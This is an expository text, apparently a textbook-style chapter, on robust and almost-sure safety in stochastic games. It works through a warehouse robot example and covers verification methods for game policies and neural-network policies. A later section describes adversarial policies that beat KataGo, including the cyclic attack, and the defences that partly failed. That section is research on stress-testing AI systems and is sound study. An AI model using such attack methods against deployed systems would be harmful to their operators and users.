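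Game theorists often look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* notes that if the opponent's only aim is to cause a collision, two policies form an equilibrium exactly when both are optimal. The controller's equilibrium policy is therefore robustly safe whenever the controller can guarantee safety with probability one.

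Real drivers usually have other aims. Suppose the driver wants to save time but considers a collision far worse than a delay, and the right aisle is the robot's fastest route. Then the robot's policy "always go right" and the driver's policy "always stay calm" form an equilibrium with no collisions. The robot's safety depends on the driver acting in their own interest. A driver who is distracted, or whose preferences the designer has misjudged, may push anyway. A Stackelberg solution has the same weakness when the two players' interests are not directly opposed, because the follower's best response may not be the worst one for the controller.

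### Robustness as a numerical margin

In temporal logic, "robust" has another common meaning. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replace the truth value of a formula with a number that measures how far a signal is from violating or satisfying it. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, use Kupferman and Vardi's phrase "robust satisfaction" in this sense.

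The margin is common in *signal temporal logic*, whose formulas describe measured quantities that change over time. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the standard rules for it. The margin of v ≥ c is v − c. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period.

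Suppose the robot must stay at least one metre from the forklift, and the measured distances are 3, 1.4 and 2 metres. The margins are 2, 0.4 and 1 metres, and the margin for the whole run is the smallest, 0.4. *Logical Signal Processing* (2020) states the general result that any signal differing from this one by less than the margin also satisfies the rule, so a measurement error of 30 centimetres would not change the verdict.

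But the margin describes a single run. It would still be 0.4 if the driver had happened to stay calm and a push would have caused a collision. Conversely, a robot might keep a distance of at least one metre against every driver, with one driver bringing it down to exactly one metre. The robot then satisfies the rule robustly in Kupferman and Vardi's sense, although its margin against that driver is zero. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) avoids the ambiguity by calling the margin the "STL satisfaction value" and reserving "robustness" for a system's ability to meet its specification when its surroundings deviate from what the designer expected.

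## Why probability one means no possible failure in finite models

In finite games, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure safety are equivalent because any failure happens after finitely many steps, and every possible finite sequence of steps has positive probability.

### From one possible collision to a positive probability

Fix a start state, a controller policy π and an opponent policy σ. A finite history *can occur* if each of its steps has positive probability, and a play can occur if all its finite beginnings can. Suppose some play that can occur enters the bad set.

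1. The play enters the bad set for the first time at some step m. Let h be the history up to that step.
2. The probability of h is the product of its m step probabilities. They are all positive, because h can occur, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.
3. Every play that begins with h violates the objective, so a violation is at least as likely as h.

If π is safe with probability one against σ, then no play that can occur under the two policies, however unlikely, reaches the bad set. If this holds for every σ, π is surely safe.

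Step 2 depends on the history being finite. An endless run of successful braking in the narrow aisle is possible but has probability zero. An objective that fails only on such an infinite play can therefore hold with probability one without being certain.

Conversely, if no play that can occur enters the bad set, a violation has probability zero. The proof of this direction needs there to be countably many histories. We can group the violating plays by their history up to the first bad state, and each of these histories has probability zero. A finite set of states gives finitely many histories of each length, so there are countably many in total. Probabilities add up over countably many disjoint events, so the probability of a violation is a sum of zeros, which is zero.

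That last step would fail if there were uncountably many histories. For example, when a machine picks a point uniformly from an interval, each point has probability zero, yet the machine always picks one. Step 2 can also fail, because a history that can occur may have probability zero. Continuous state spaces therefore need different arguments.

Both directions use only whether each step probability is zero or positive. Two models with the same states, actions and supports therefore have the same robustly safe policies and the same winning region, whatever their exact probabilities. We can check whether a memoryless controller policy is safe by using a graph with an arrow from each state to every state that could come next under that policy. The policy is safe exactly when no path in this graph leads from the start to the bad set.

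### Safe policies do not need randomness

Let W be the winning region, and suppose π is robustly safe from a state s in W but randomises there. Then every action that π plays at s with positive probability leads only to states in W, whatever the opponent does.

To see why, suppose some opponent action could lead from s to a state t outside W when the controller plays a. The rest of π from t onwards is itself a policy, and because t is outside W, some opponent policy causes a collision against it with positive probability. An opponent who takes that action at s and follows that policy from t therefore causes a collision with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption that π is robustly safe from s.

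Choosing one such action in every state of W gives a memoryless deterministic policy that never leaves W. Since W contains no bad states, this policy is surely safe. Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, prove the result for a team of controllers that randomise independently. Each controller can play its part of the chosen joint action, so the team does not need a shared source of randomness for this objective.

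The warehouse robot is robustly safe if it tosses a coin at s0 to choose between holding and going left, and always retreats at s1. It stays safe if the designer replaces the coin toss with either action. If the robot instead brakes at s1 one time in a million and otherwise retreats, it is not robustly safe, because braking can lead to b.

The result applies only to guarantees with probability exactly one. Suppose the robot and the forklift reach a junction at the same moment and each picks one of two lanes. They collide if they pick the same lane and otherwise never meet again. If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose its lane, it stays safe with probability ½ whatever the driver does. If it uses a fixed lane instead, its guaranteed probability of safety is zero, because the driver might pick that lane too.

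### One random driver refutes every unsafe policy

Let σ* be the opponent policy that picks each available action with equal probability in every state. If some opponent policy refutes a controller policy π, then σ* refutes it too.

Suppose σ refutes π. Then some history h of m steps ends in the bad set and has positive probability under π and σ. Let k be the largest number of actions the opponent has in any state. At each step, σ* picks the action that σ would need with probability at least 1/k, and everything else in the step stays the same. Therefore

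Pr(π, σ*)[h] ≥ (1/k)ᵐ × Pr(π, σ)[h] > 0.

Equal probabilities are only a convenience. Any memoryless opponent that gives every action a positive probability would do.

The earlier robot, which always goes left and brakes at s1 only after a calm meeting, is safe against every memoryless deterministic driver. But σ* may be calm at the first meeting and push at the second, and the robot may then brake and slip. This history, s0, o1, s0, o1, s1, b, has probability ½ × ½ × 0.01 = 0.0025. Because that is positive, the policy is not almost surely safe.

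The random driver needs no memory and no knowledge of the robot's policy, but it is not the most dangerous driver. A robot that always goes right collides on its first errand with probability 0.05 against σ* and 0.1 against a driver who always pushes. When the controller must instead reach a goal with probability one, the opponent may need infinite memory, as in hide-or-run. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014) report in *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* that a count of the rounds is always enough.

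Fixing σ* turns the game into an MDP in which only the controller makes decisions. The same policies are almost surely safe in this MDP as in the original game. Engineers who assign a positive probability to every move a driver can make therefore reach the same almost-sure verdicts as those who treat the driver as an opponent. The choice of probabilities would matter for a weaker guarantee, such as safety with probability 0.99.

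Random testing may still be an impractical way to find unsafe policies. If a collision requires 30 particular choices in a row from a driver with two options each time, σ* makes all of them with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

The random driver σ* also shows why the order of the quantifiers doesn't matter. Suppose that for every opponent policy, the controller has some policy that is safe against it with probability one. Then the controller has a policy that is safe against σ*. If any opponent could reach the bad set with positive probability against that policy, σ* would too, so the same policy is safe against all opponents.

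This argument requires the class Σ of permitted opponents to include a fully random one. At the two-lane junction, suppose Σ contains only a driver who always takes the first lane and one who always takes the second. The robot has a safe reply to each driver, but no single policy is safe against both. If Σ also contains a driver who tosses a coin, the robot has no safe reply to that driver, so the two statements agree again.

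### Near-perfect safety implies perfect safety

In a finite game, a limit-sure guarantee holds only in states where a single policy achieves probability one, even though the guarantee may use a different policy for each error ε. This is because outside the winning region, no policy can guarantee a risk below some fixed positive amount.

Let n be the number of states, p the smallest positive transition probability and k, as before, the largest number of opponent actions in a state. Sort states into layers:

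- Layer 0 contains the bad states.
- Layer i + 1 contains every state outside the earlier layers where, for each controller action, some opponent action leads with positive probability to layer i or lower.

Each new layer contains at least one state, so the process stops after fewer than n rounds. In any state left over, the controller has an action that leads only to left-over states, whatever the opponent does. By always choosing such an action, it avoids the bad set forever, so all left-over states belong to W. Every state outside W is therefore in some layer. The layers also give an algorithm for computing W.

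Now suppose that play starts in layer i and the opponent follows σ*. Whatever action the controller takes, the opponent picks a suitable reply with probability at least 1/k, and the transition then leads to a lower layer with probability at least p. This holds for each controller action, so it also holds for any random mixture of them. After at most i such steps, play is in the bad set. The probability of a collision within n steps is therefore at least

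(p/k)ⁱ ≥ (p/k)ⁿ.

From a state outside W, no controller policy can guarantee safety with probability above 1 − (p/k)ⁿ. So if the controller can guarantee safety with probability arbitrarily close to one, the state is in W, and some policy guarantees safety with probability exactly one.

In the warehouse, layer 0 contains b, layer 1 contains s2 and layer 2 contains o2. The other three states belong to no layer, because the robot can hold at s0 and retreat at s1. From o2, the random driver pushes with probability ½ and the brake then fails with probability 0.1, so the chance of a collision within two steps is 0.05. The general formula, with p = 0.01, k = 2 and n = 6, gives 0.005⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. This bound is very loose, but the proof only requires it to be positive. From o2, the robot can guarantee safety with probability at most 0.9, which it achieves by braking if necessary and then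 holding in the bay forever.

The bound also shows that, against the random driver, a play eventually enters either W or the bad set with probability one, because every stretch of n steps outside W carries at least the same positive risk of a collision. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this property of uniformly random play and use it to start an algorithm for games where a player tries to reach a target.

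*Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof, without an explicit bound. The proof starts with the set K(m) of all team policies that guarantee safety with probability at least 1 − 1/m, for m = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each set contains the next, and none is empty if the team can win limit-surely. The sets are also *closed*: the limit of any convergent sequence of policies in K(m) is also in K(m). The space of all policies is *compact*, and in a compact space a shrinking sequence of non-empty closed sets always has a point in common. A policy that belongs to every K(m) guarantees safety with probability one.

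The sets are closed because any loss of safety happens at a definite step. For a fixed opponent, the probability of staying safe for the first N steps varies continuously with the policy, and the probability of staying safe forever is the infimum of these values over all N. If every policy in a convergent sequence guarantees at least a 0.99 probability of staying safe for the first N steps, for every N, then so does the limit policy. The probability of reaching a goal is instead a supremum over N, and it can drop sharply at the limit policy.

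### Why reaching a goal is different

Brice and colleagues illustrate the collapse with two robots that must get past a guarded door. In each round, each robot either crosses or hides, and the opponent scans one of them. The door is narrow, so if both robots cross, they break and the team loses. If exactly one crosses and the opponent scans the other, the team wins. Otherwise, the round starts again.

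If the robots share a coin that the opponent can't see, they can agree that the first robot crosses on heads and the second on tails. They never cross together, and they win each round with probability ½, so they eventually win with probability one. They still don't win surely, because the opponent could guess right every time.

Without a shared coin, suppose each robot independently crosses with probability ε in every round. Whichever robot the opponent scans, the team wins the round with probability ε(1 − ε) and loses with probability ε². Otherwise it tries again. Its overall chance of winning is

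ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

The team can make this probability arbitrarily close to one but can't reach one. If both robots ever have a positive probability of crossing in the same round, they may break. If at most one robot might cross in each round, the opponent can always scan that one, and the team never gets through. As ε shrinks to zero, the policies approach the one where both robots hide forever, which wins with probability zero.

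Sometimes the controller can come close to certainty by learning. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) describe two card games in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. In the first, one card is missing from a 52-card deck. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, and must eventually name the missing card. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 looks on average, it wins with probability one. It doesn't win surely, because one of the remaining cards might never appear on top.

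In the second game, someone has added a duplicate of one card, and the player must name that card. If the player looks for long enough, the card that has appeared most often is very probably the duplicate. But however long the player waits, there is a positive chance that another card has appeared more often, so the player can win limit-surely but not almost surely.

| Game | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
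|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded door, shared coin | no | yes | yes |
| Guarded door, separate coins | no | no | yes |
| Missing card | no | yes | yes |
| Duplicate card | no | no | yes |
| Any of these, if the only aim is never to lose by breaking or guessing wrong | yes | yes | yes |

The last row gives the safety part of each game. The robots can hide forever, and the card player can refuse to guess. The three notions differ because the controller must also make progress, which involves either a risk or a wait that might never end.

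The order of the quantifiers can also matter when the aim is to reach a goal. In an example from *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, two robots push an object towards the left or right side of a sliding door while the opponent opens one side. If both push towards the open side, the object goes through. If both push towards the closed side, they try again, and if they push in different directions, the object breaks. When each robot tosses its own coin, the object goes through with probability ¼ and breaks with probability ½ each round, so the team succeeds overall with probability ⅓. Brice and colleagues show that the team can't guarantee more than this if it commits to a strategy first.

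If the opponent commits first, both robots can keep pushing toward a side that the opponent opens with positive probability, and they succeed with probability one. If the aim were only to keep the object intact, both robots could push left in every round. This would keep it intact in every possible run, whoever commits first.

Brice and colleagues prove that whether a memoryless team policy reaches its goal with probability one depends only on which actions it gives positive probability. The graph of possible transitions is enough to decide this, as it is for safety, but reaching a goal with probability one can still allow plays that fail.

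### Changing the numbers and changing the graph

Suppose the floor in the wide aisle gets worse and the brake at s1 slips with probability 0.3 instead of 0.01. The winning region is still s0, o1 and s1, because braking at s1 was already unsafe and retreating is still safe. The same policies are robustly safe as before. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen give this insensitivity to errors in the transition probabilities as one reason to study probability-one questions. They add that when a lower probability of success is enough, choosing the right threshold is hard because the model is a simplification.

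If a robot does brake at s1 and the driver always pushes, the change would bring the first collision forward from a hundred blocked trips to about three, on average. The almost-sure verdict is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two unsafe designs.

A much smaller change can have a much larger effect. Suppose that retreating from s1 has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in a collision, perhaps because the robot can misjudge the space behind it, and that the modeller left this out. With that transition included:

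1. Both actions at s1 can now lead to b, so s1 joins s2 in layer 1.
2. The driver can push at either crossing, so o1 and o2 are both in layer 2.
3. At s0, the robot can still hold, so s0 is in no layer.

The winning region shrinks from three states to one, and holding is the only safe action left, so the robot can no longer run any errands.

In practice, little has changed. A robot that goes left and retreats whenever the forklift blocks it would have about a one-in-a-million risk of collision over a thousand blocked trips. At a thousand blocked trips a day, it would take about 2,700 years on average to have its first collision. But if the driver always pushes and the robot keeps running forever, a collision is eventually certain, just as it is with a brake that slips three times in ten. The risk over a fixed number of trips falls smoothly to zero as retreating becomes more reliable, but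 the winning region changes only when the probability of failure is exactly zero.

The guarantee therefore depends on which transitions the modeller leaves out. Data can't establish that a transition is impossible. If retreating fails once in a billion times, a test of a million retreats has a 0.999 probability of showing no failures. That result is good evidence that failures are rare, but a proof of almost-sure safety requires them to be impossible. Conversely, a model that includes every physically conceivable failure may have an empty winning region, because even a parked robot could be hit by a runaway forklift.

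Designers can at least make some of these assumptions explicit. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start with a specification that no controller can meet and look for restrictions on the environment that would make it achievable. Their method first removes as few of the environment's possible moves as it can. In the warehouse with imperfect retreats, removing just the driver's push at o1 would let the robot safely use the wide aisle again. A site manager could try to enforce this restriction with a rule for drivers.

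An assumption of this kind can also make a specification achievable for the wrong reason. One of their examples is a device that must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything immediately after a cancel signal. If the environment always sends the signal, the device can never grant a request. Assuming that nobody ever sends the signal makes the specification achievable, but it also allows a design that ignores the signal. In the warehouse, a robot designed on the assumption that the driver never pushes at o1 might have no procedure for s1.

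## Checking a given policy

In a finite game, whether a given controller policy is robustly safe depends only on which transitions are possible, so a computer can check the policy by searching a graph.

### Searching the graph of one policy

The search works for any *finite-memory* policy, which records what it needs to know about the past in one of finitely many memory states. The policy chooses its action from the current game state s and memory state m, and it updates m after every step. A memoryless policy has just one memory state. The procedure is:

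1. Start with the pair (s, m) made up of the start state and the initial memory state.
2. If the controller moves in s, follow every action that the policy plays there with positive probability. If the opponent moves, follow every action the opponent has.
3. For each of these actions, draw an arrow to every state in its support, paired with the updated memory state.
4. Repeat this for each new pair. If a pair contains a bad state, the policy is not robustly safe. If the search runs out of new pairs without finding a bad state, the policy is robustly safe.

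If the players move simultaneously, step 2 combines each action the policy might play with each action of the opponent.

The graph has no memory states for the opponent, but it still covers opponents who remember the past or act at random. Every play against such an opponent follows arrows in the graph. Conversely, an opponent who makes the moves along a given finite path produces that path with positive probability.

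The search looks at each pair and each arrow at most once. With |S| game states and |M| memory states, there are at most |S| × |M| pairs, and at most |M| times as many arrows as the game has transitions. The search therefore takes time linear in the size of the graph, but the graph can be enormous. On a floor with 100 cells, a robot and three forklifts have 100⁴ (100 million) joint positions, and each extra forklift multiplies that number by 100.

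The graph must also include any transition an attacker could add. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) studies attackers who tamper with a Markov chain, such as the one that results from fixing a memoryless policy in an MDP. Attackers who can only change the probabilities of existing transitions can't break almost-sure safety, because they add no new transitions. Other attackers can add them. In a warehouse example, the attacker removes a shelf or a barrel, which lets the robot reach hazards that were unreachable in the original graph, so a search of that graph would miss the danger.

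### A script for the opponent, or an invariant

For the policy that always goes left and brakes when the forklift blocks it, the search starts at s0 and reaches o1. The driver has two moves there, which lead to s0 and s1. From s1, braking leads to s0 or b, so the search finds the path s0, o1, s1, b.

In this path, the opponent pushes at the first meeting. The driver doesn't control the brake, so pushing causes a collision with a probability of only 0.01, but any positive probability means the policy isn't robustly safe.

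Now let the robot retreat at s1 instead. The search again visits s0, o1 and s1, but the only arrow from s1 now leads back to s0. No new states are left, so the policy is safe. The three visited states form an *inductive invariant*, which is a set with the following properties:

- It contains the start.
- It contains no bad state.
- Every arrow from a member of the set leads to another member.

By induction, a play that starts in such a set stays in it forever. Anyone can check the three properties without repeating the search or trusting the program that ran it. If the search finishes without finding a bad state, the pairs it visited form an inductive invariant, so every completed check produces either a script or an invariant.

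A set larger than the visited one may also be invariant and have a much shorter description, such as "the robot is outside the narrow aisle". In continuous systems, barrier functions describe such sets with an inequality. But a set that leaves out the bad states may not be closed. For the retreating robot, the set of all states except b contains s2, from which braking can lead to b. The policy is still safe, because a robot that starts in the bay never reaches s2. So failing to prove that one particular set is invariant doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

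The earlier robot that always goes left and brakes only after a calm meeting shows why the search uses pairs. Write c for "the last meeting was calm" and n for "it was not, or there was none". The search finds the path

(s0, n), (o1, n), (s0, c), (o1, c), (s1, c), b,

which gives the script "stay calm once, then push". A search that ignored the memory would have to allow both retreating and braking at s1. It would then report the shorter script "push at the first meeting", which fails against this robot because it retreats the first time.

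### When the policy is a neural network

A neural network usually takes continuous measurements as input, so a program can't list every possible input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the available methods into step-wise checks, which examine a single decision, and multi-step checks, which follow the policy and its environment over time.

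A step-wise check tests whether any input in a set X produces an output in a set Y of unsafe outputs. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains all sensor readings within a noise limit of the correct one, and the unsafe output is "go forward". Exact solvers can return an input that causes the mistake, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

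Passing such checks doesn't make a policy safe over time. A robot that never drives into an obstacle directly ahead may still go right at s0, because the narrow aisle is clear at that moment. But step-wise checks can complete a proof if the engineer already has an invariant. If no possible sensor reading at s0 makes the network go right, and none at s1 makes it brake, then {s0, o1, s1} is closed and the robot is safe against every driver.

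Without an invariant, a multi-step check starts from a set of possible states and computes which states can follow after one step, two steps and so on. The exact sets soon have complicated shapes, so the program replaces them with simpler, larger ones, which is called *over-approximation*. If none of the larger sets overlaps the bad set, the system cannot reach the bad set under this policy within the steps computed. If every new set lies inside those already computed, their union is an inductive invariant and the result holds forever.

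If a larger set does touch the bad set, the result may be a false alarm. For example, suppose two units inside a network both output the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the robot brakes if

(first unit) − (second unit) − 0.6

is positive. The true value is always −0.6, so the robot never brakes. A program that tracks only the range of each unit doesn't know that the two numbers are equal. It computes a range from −1.6 to 0.4 and can't rule out braking. If it splits the inputs at 0.5 and treats each half separately, the range is −1.1 to −0.1 in both halves, which proves that the robot never brakes. Verification programs repeat this kind of splitting automatically, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

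In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) give a clear example of a false alarm over several steps. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, following another car without hitting it, and balancing a pendulum. The policies are probabilistic, and there is no opponent. Their program computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. To save time, it can merge a new set of states into an earlier one that contains it.

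| Task | Steps | Shape of the sets | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large start region | 20 | rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, large start region | 20 | rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large start region | 20 | octagons | yes | 0.0 | 33 |
| Following a car | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | no | 0.057 | 69 |

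The first three rows concern the same task over the same 20 steps. The 0.63 came from rectangles that had grown large enough to overlap the failure states, and using octagons removed the overlap. The bounds of 0.031 and 0.057 don't establish whether almost-sure safety holds, since the true probabilities could be zero or positive. An engineer can check whether an alarm is real by trying to reproduce it with the actual network, or by repeating the computation with finer sets.

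The step counts in the table are typically the largest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. Their policies turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every action a positive probability. For almost-sure safety, such a policy therefore counts as playing every action in every state. In the warehouse, the robot would sometimes brake at s1, however low the score for braking, unless the designer made it always take the highest-scoring action.

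The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes the scale of current systems by task and running time, for fully connected networks trained for aircraft collision avoidance, formation flying and two small control games, CartPole and LunarLander. All the tests are step-wise. The hardest version of the problem is to find every input that leads to an unsafe action. On one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The faster result is useful for repairing the network, but it misses nearly a tenth of the unsafe region.

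Marzari and colleagues report that the field has no standard benchmarks for multi-step checks. They also describe two open problems that matter for robust safety. The first concerns recurrent networks, whose hidden state serves as the memory state m. Current methods over-approximate the hidden states, including some that no real history could produce, which causes more false alarms. The second concerns strategic opponents, which change both what a verifier has to prove and how hard the proof is. The neural-network results above therefore don't cover every opponent action, as the graph search does.

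### Playing opponents against the policy

If a system is too large or complicated for these methods, engineers can test it by running it against opponents. The result depends heavily on the opponent. If the robot always goes right and the driver pushes once in a hundred meetings, as in the background example, a collision happens on 0.1% of visits to the narrow aisle. The probability of seeing no collisions in 1,000 visits is then about 0.37.

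With this driver, a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision requires about 3,000 visits, compared with 29 for a driver who always pushes. The graph search finds the path s0, o2, s2, b without any trial runs.

A thousand visits without a collision show with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 0.3% per visit, if the driver behaves as in the test. With a driver who always pushes, the same robot collides on 10% of its visits.

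Combining a test with model checking doesn't remove this dependence if the opponent is already part of the model. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021), Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues trained an agent to cross a 6 × 6 grid while opponents tried to collide with it. Two opponents patrolled fixed cells near the goal, and a third learned from experience. They then built a Markov chain from the agent's behaviour against the learning opponent and used a model checker to compute the agent's probability of reaching the goal. Because a Markov chain leaves no choices open, the calculation covers only that opponent.

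An opponent who moves at random can expose any unsafe policy, as the previous section showed, but may take far too long. A better approach is to train the opponent. Once the controller's policy is fixed, the opponent faces an MDP and can use reinforcement learning to make the controller fail. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a trained attacker did 4.8 times as much damage as a random one in a simplified poker game with 5,531 states. The trained attacker took legal actions away from the player, so it changed the rules of the game as well as exploiting weaknesses in the policy.

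Attackers that stay within the rules can also be effective. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of policies trained to play the fighting game Street Fighter. The experimenters held each policy fixed and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. In every case, the opponent won more than half of its games.

### The attacks on Go programs

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, is the controller. Its policy is fixed, and the bad set contains the positions in which KataGo has lost.

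The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read its weights. It started with random weights and trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

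The first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

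They repeated the training against the patched program and obtained a completely different attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. According to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save its ring of stones but doesn't take them. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

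This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without search. KataGo measures search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched version and 97.3% against the original. When KataGo used ten million visits, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

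The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, so other policies do much better against it than KataGo does. A lost game alone wouldn't show that KataGo could have done better, because nobody knows which player can force a win from the empty board. One member of the team, an expert player, also learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

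KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a later version using only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), the most recent systematic study among these works, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions, which now included more examples. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, the team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence.

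| Defence | New attack | Visits used by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 version | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 version | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 version | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
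| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. All the other attacks are variants of the cyclic one. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the variants about equally easy to defend against, while a program that has learned to handle one may still lose to another. The vision transformer also loses, so convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause, and the team suspects training by self-play.

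The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project, reports that the cyclic attacker with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 version won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits instead of 512. That is a large practical improvement, but a policy that loses 4% of its games to some opponent is not almost surely safe against every opponent.

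### What a found attack proves and a failed one does not

A single lost game refutes robust satisfaction, because its moves form a finite path to the bad set, like the path that the graph search finds in the warehouse. The attacker doesn't have to play well or in a typical way, as long as its moves are legal and the policy is the one under test. A loss in a simulator refutes the policy only for the simulated model, so the engineer still has to check that the real system allows the same moves.

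A policy that withstands one attack may still lose to another opponent. The patched KataGo beat the passing attacker 1,000 times in a row but, when playing without search, lost every game to the cyclic attacker. Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple attacks by hand, and none worked well against the patched program. Go players had used KataGo for about three years before the attacks, and as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited either weakness.

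The arms race shows that a failed search for an attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did relatively poorly against the version of KataGo it trained against. But the attacker from the ninth round, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

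Failed attacks do provide evidence about how much computation a successful attack would need. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by this amount, and the last attacker in the arms race used 26% as much computation as the version it defeated. Such a figure may be useful to a designer who expects attackers with limited resources. Showing that no attack exists would require an invariant that covers every legal reply, and Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for the graph search.

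## Computing a safe policy and the states from which one exists

When a policy fails the check, a different policy may still be safe. An algorithm that works backwards from the bad set finds all the states from which a safe policy exists and computes one for them.

### Working backwards from the bad set

The algorithm collects the layers from the earlier proof in a set D, the opponent's *attractor* to the bad set. It starts with the bad states and repeatedly adds each opponent state where at least one action can lead into D and each controller state where every action can. The states left outside D form the winning region W.

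Recomputing the layers round by round requires rescanning the game up to once per state. The version below avoids this by storing in open[s] the number of actions at each controller state s that still look safe.

```
D ← bad states
queue ← bad states
for each controller state s: open[s] ← number of actions at s

while the queue is not empty:
    take a state t from the queue
    for each pair (s, a) with t in the support of a at s:
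        if s is outside D and (s, a) is unmarked:
            mark (s, a)
            if the opponent moves in s:
                add s to D and to the queue
            else:
                open[s] ← open[s] − 1
                if open[s] = 0: add s to D and to the queue

W ← all states outside D
permitted actions at a controller state in W ← its unmarked actions
```

On the warehouse game, the run takes three steps:

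| State taken from the queue | Newly marked actions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| b | brake at s1, brake at s2 | s1 still has retreat; s2 has nothing left and joins D |
| s2 | push at o2 | o2 joins D |
| o2 | right at s0 | s0 still has hold and left |

The queue is now empty, so W contains s0, o1 and s1. The robot may hold or go left at s0, and it must retreat at s1.

Each state enters the queue at most once, so the algorithm examines each transition at most once. If every state has a list of the actions that can lead to it, the running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. In the warehouse example, the algorithm examines only five of the 13 transitions. For simultaneous moves, the algorithm marks a controller action as soon as it finds an opponent action that, together with it, could lead into D, and the running time is still linear.

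### Why the result is correct

The earlier proof with layers covers both directions. A controller that starts in W and always picks unmarked actions never enters D. No controller policy is robustly safe from D, because an opponent who moves at random reaches the bad set with positive probability.

In a turn-based game, the opponent doesn't need randomness. It can always play the action that caused its current state to join D. Then, whatever the controller does, the play has a positive probability of moving from any state in D that isn't bad to one that joined earlier.

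In the warehouse, this opponent policy is "push at o2". The designer therefore gets a safe policy for the states in W and a specific opponent policy to consider for the others. With simultaneous moves, the opponent may have to randomise because it can't see the action it needs to respond to.

The same result has a compact description as a *fixed point*, a set that an operation leaves unchanged. For a set Y, let Stay(Y) contain the non-bad states from which the controller can make sure that the next state is in Y. The winning region is the largest set with

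Y = Stay(Y),

which researchers write as νY. Stay(Y). To compute it, start with all states and apply Stay until nothing changes. The word "largest" matters, because the empty set also solves the equation.

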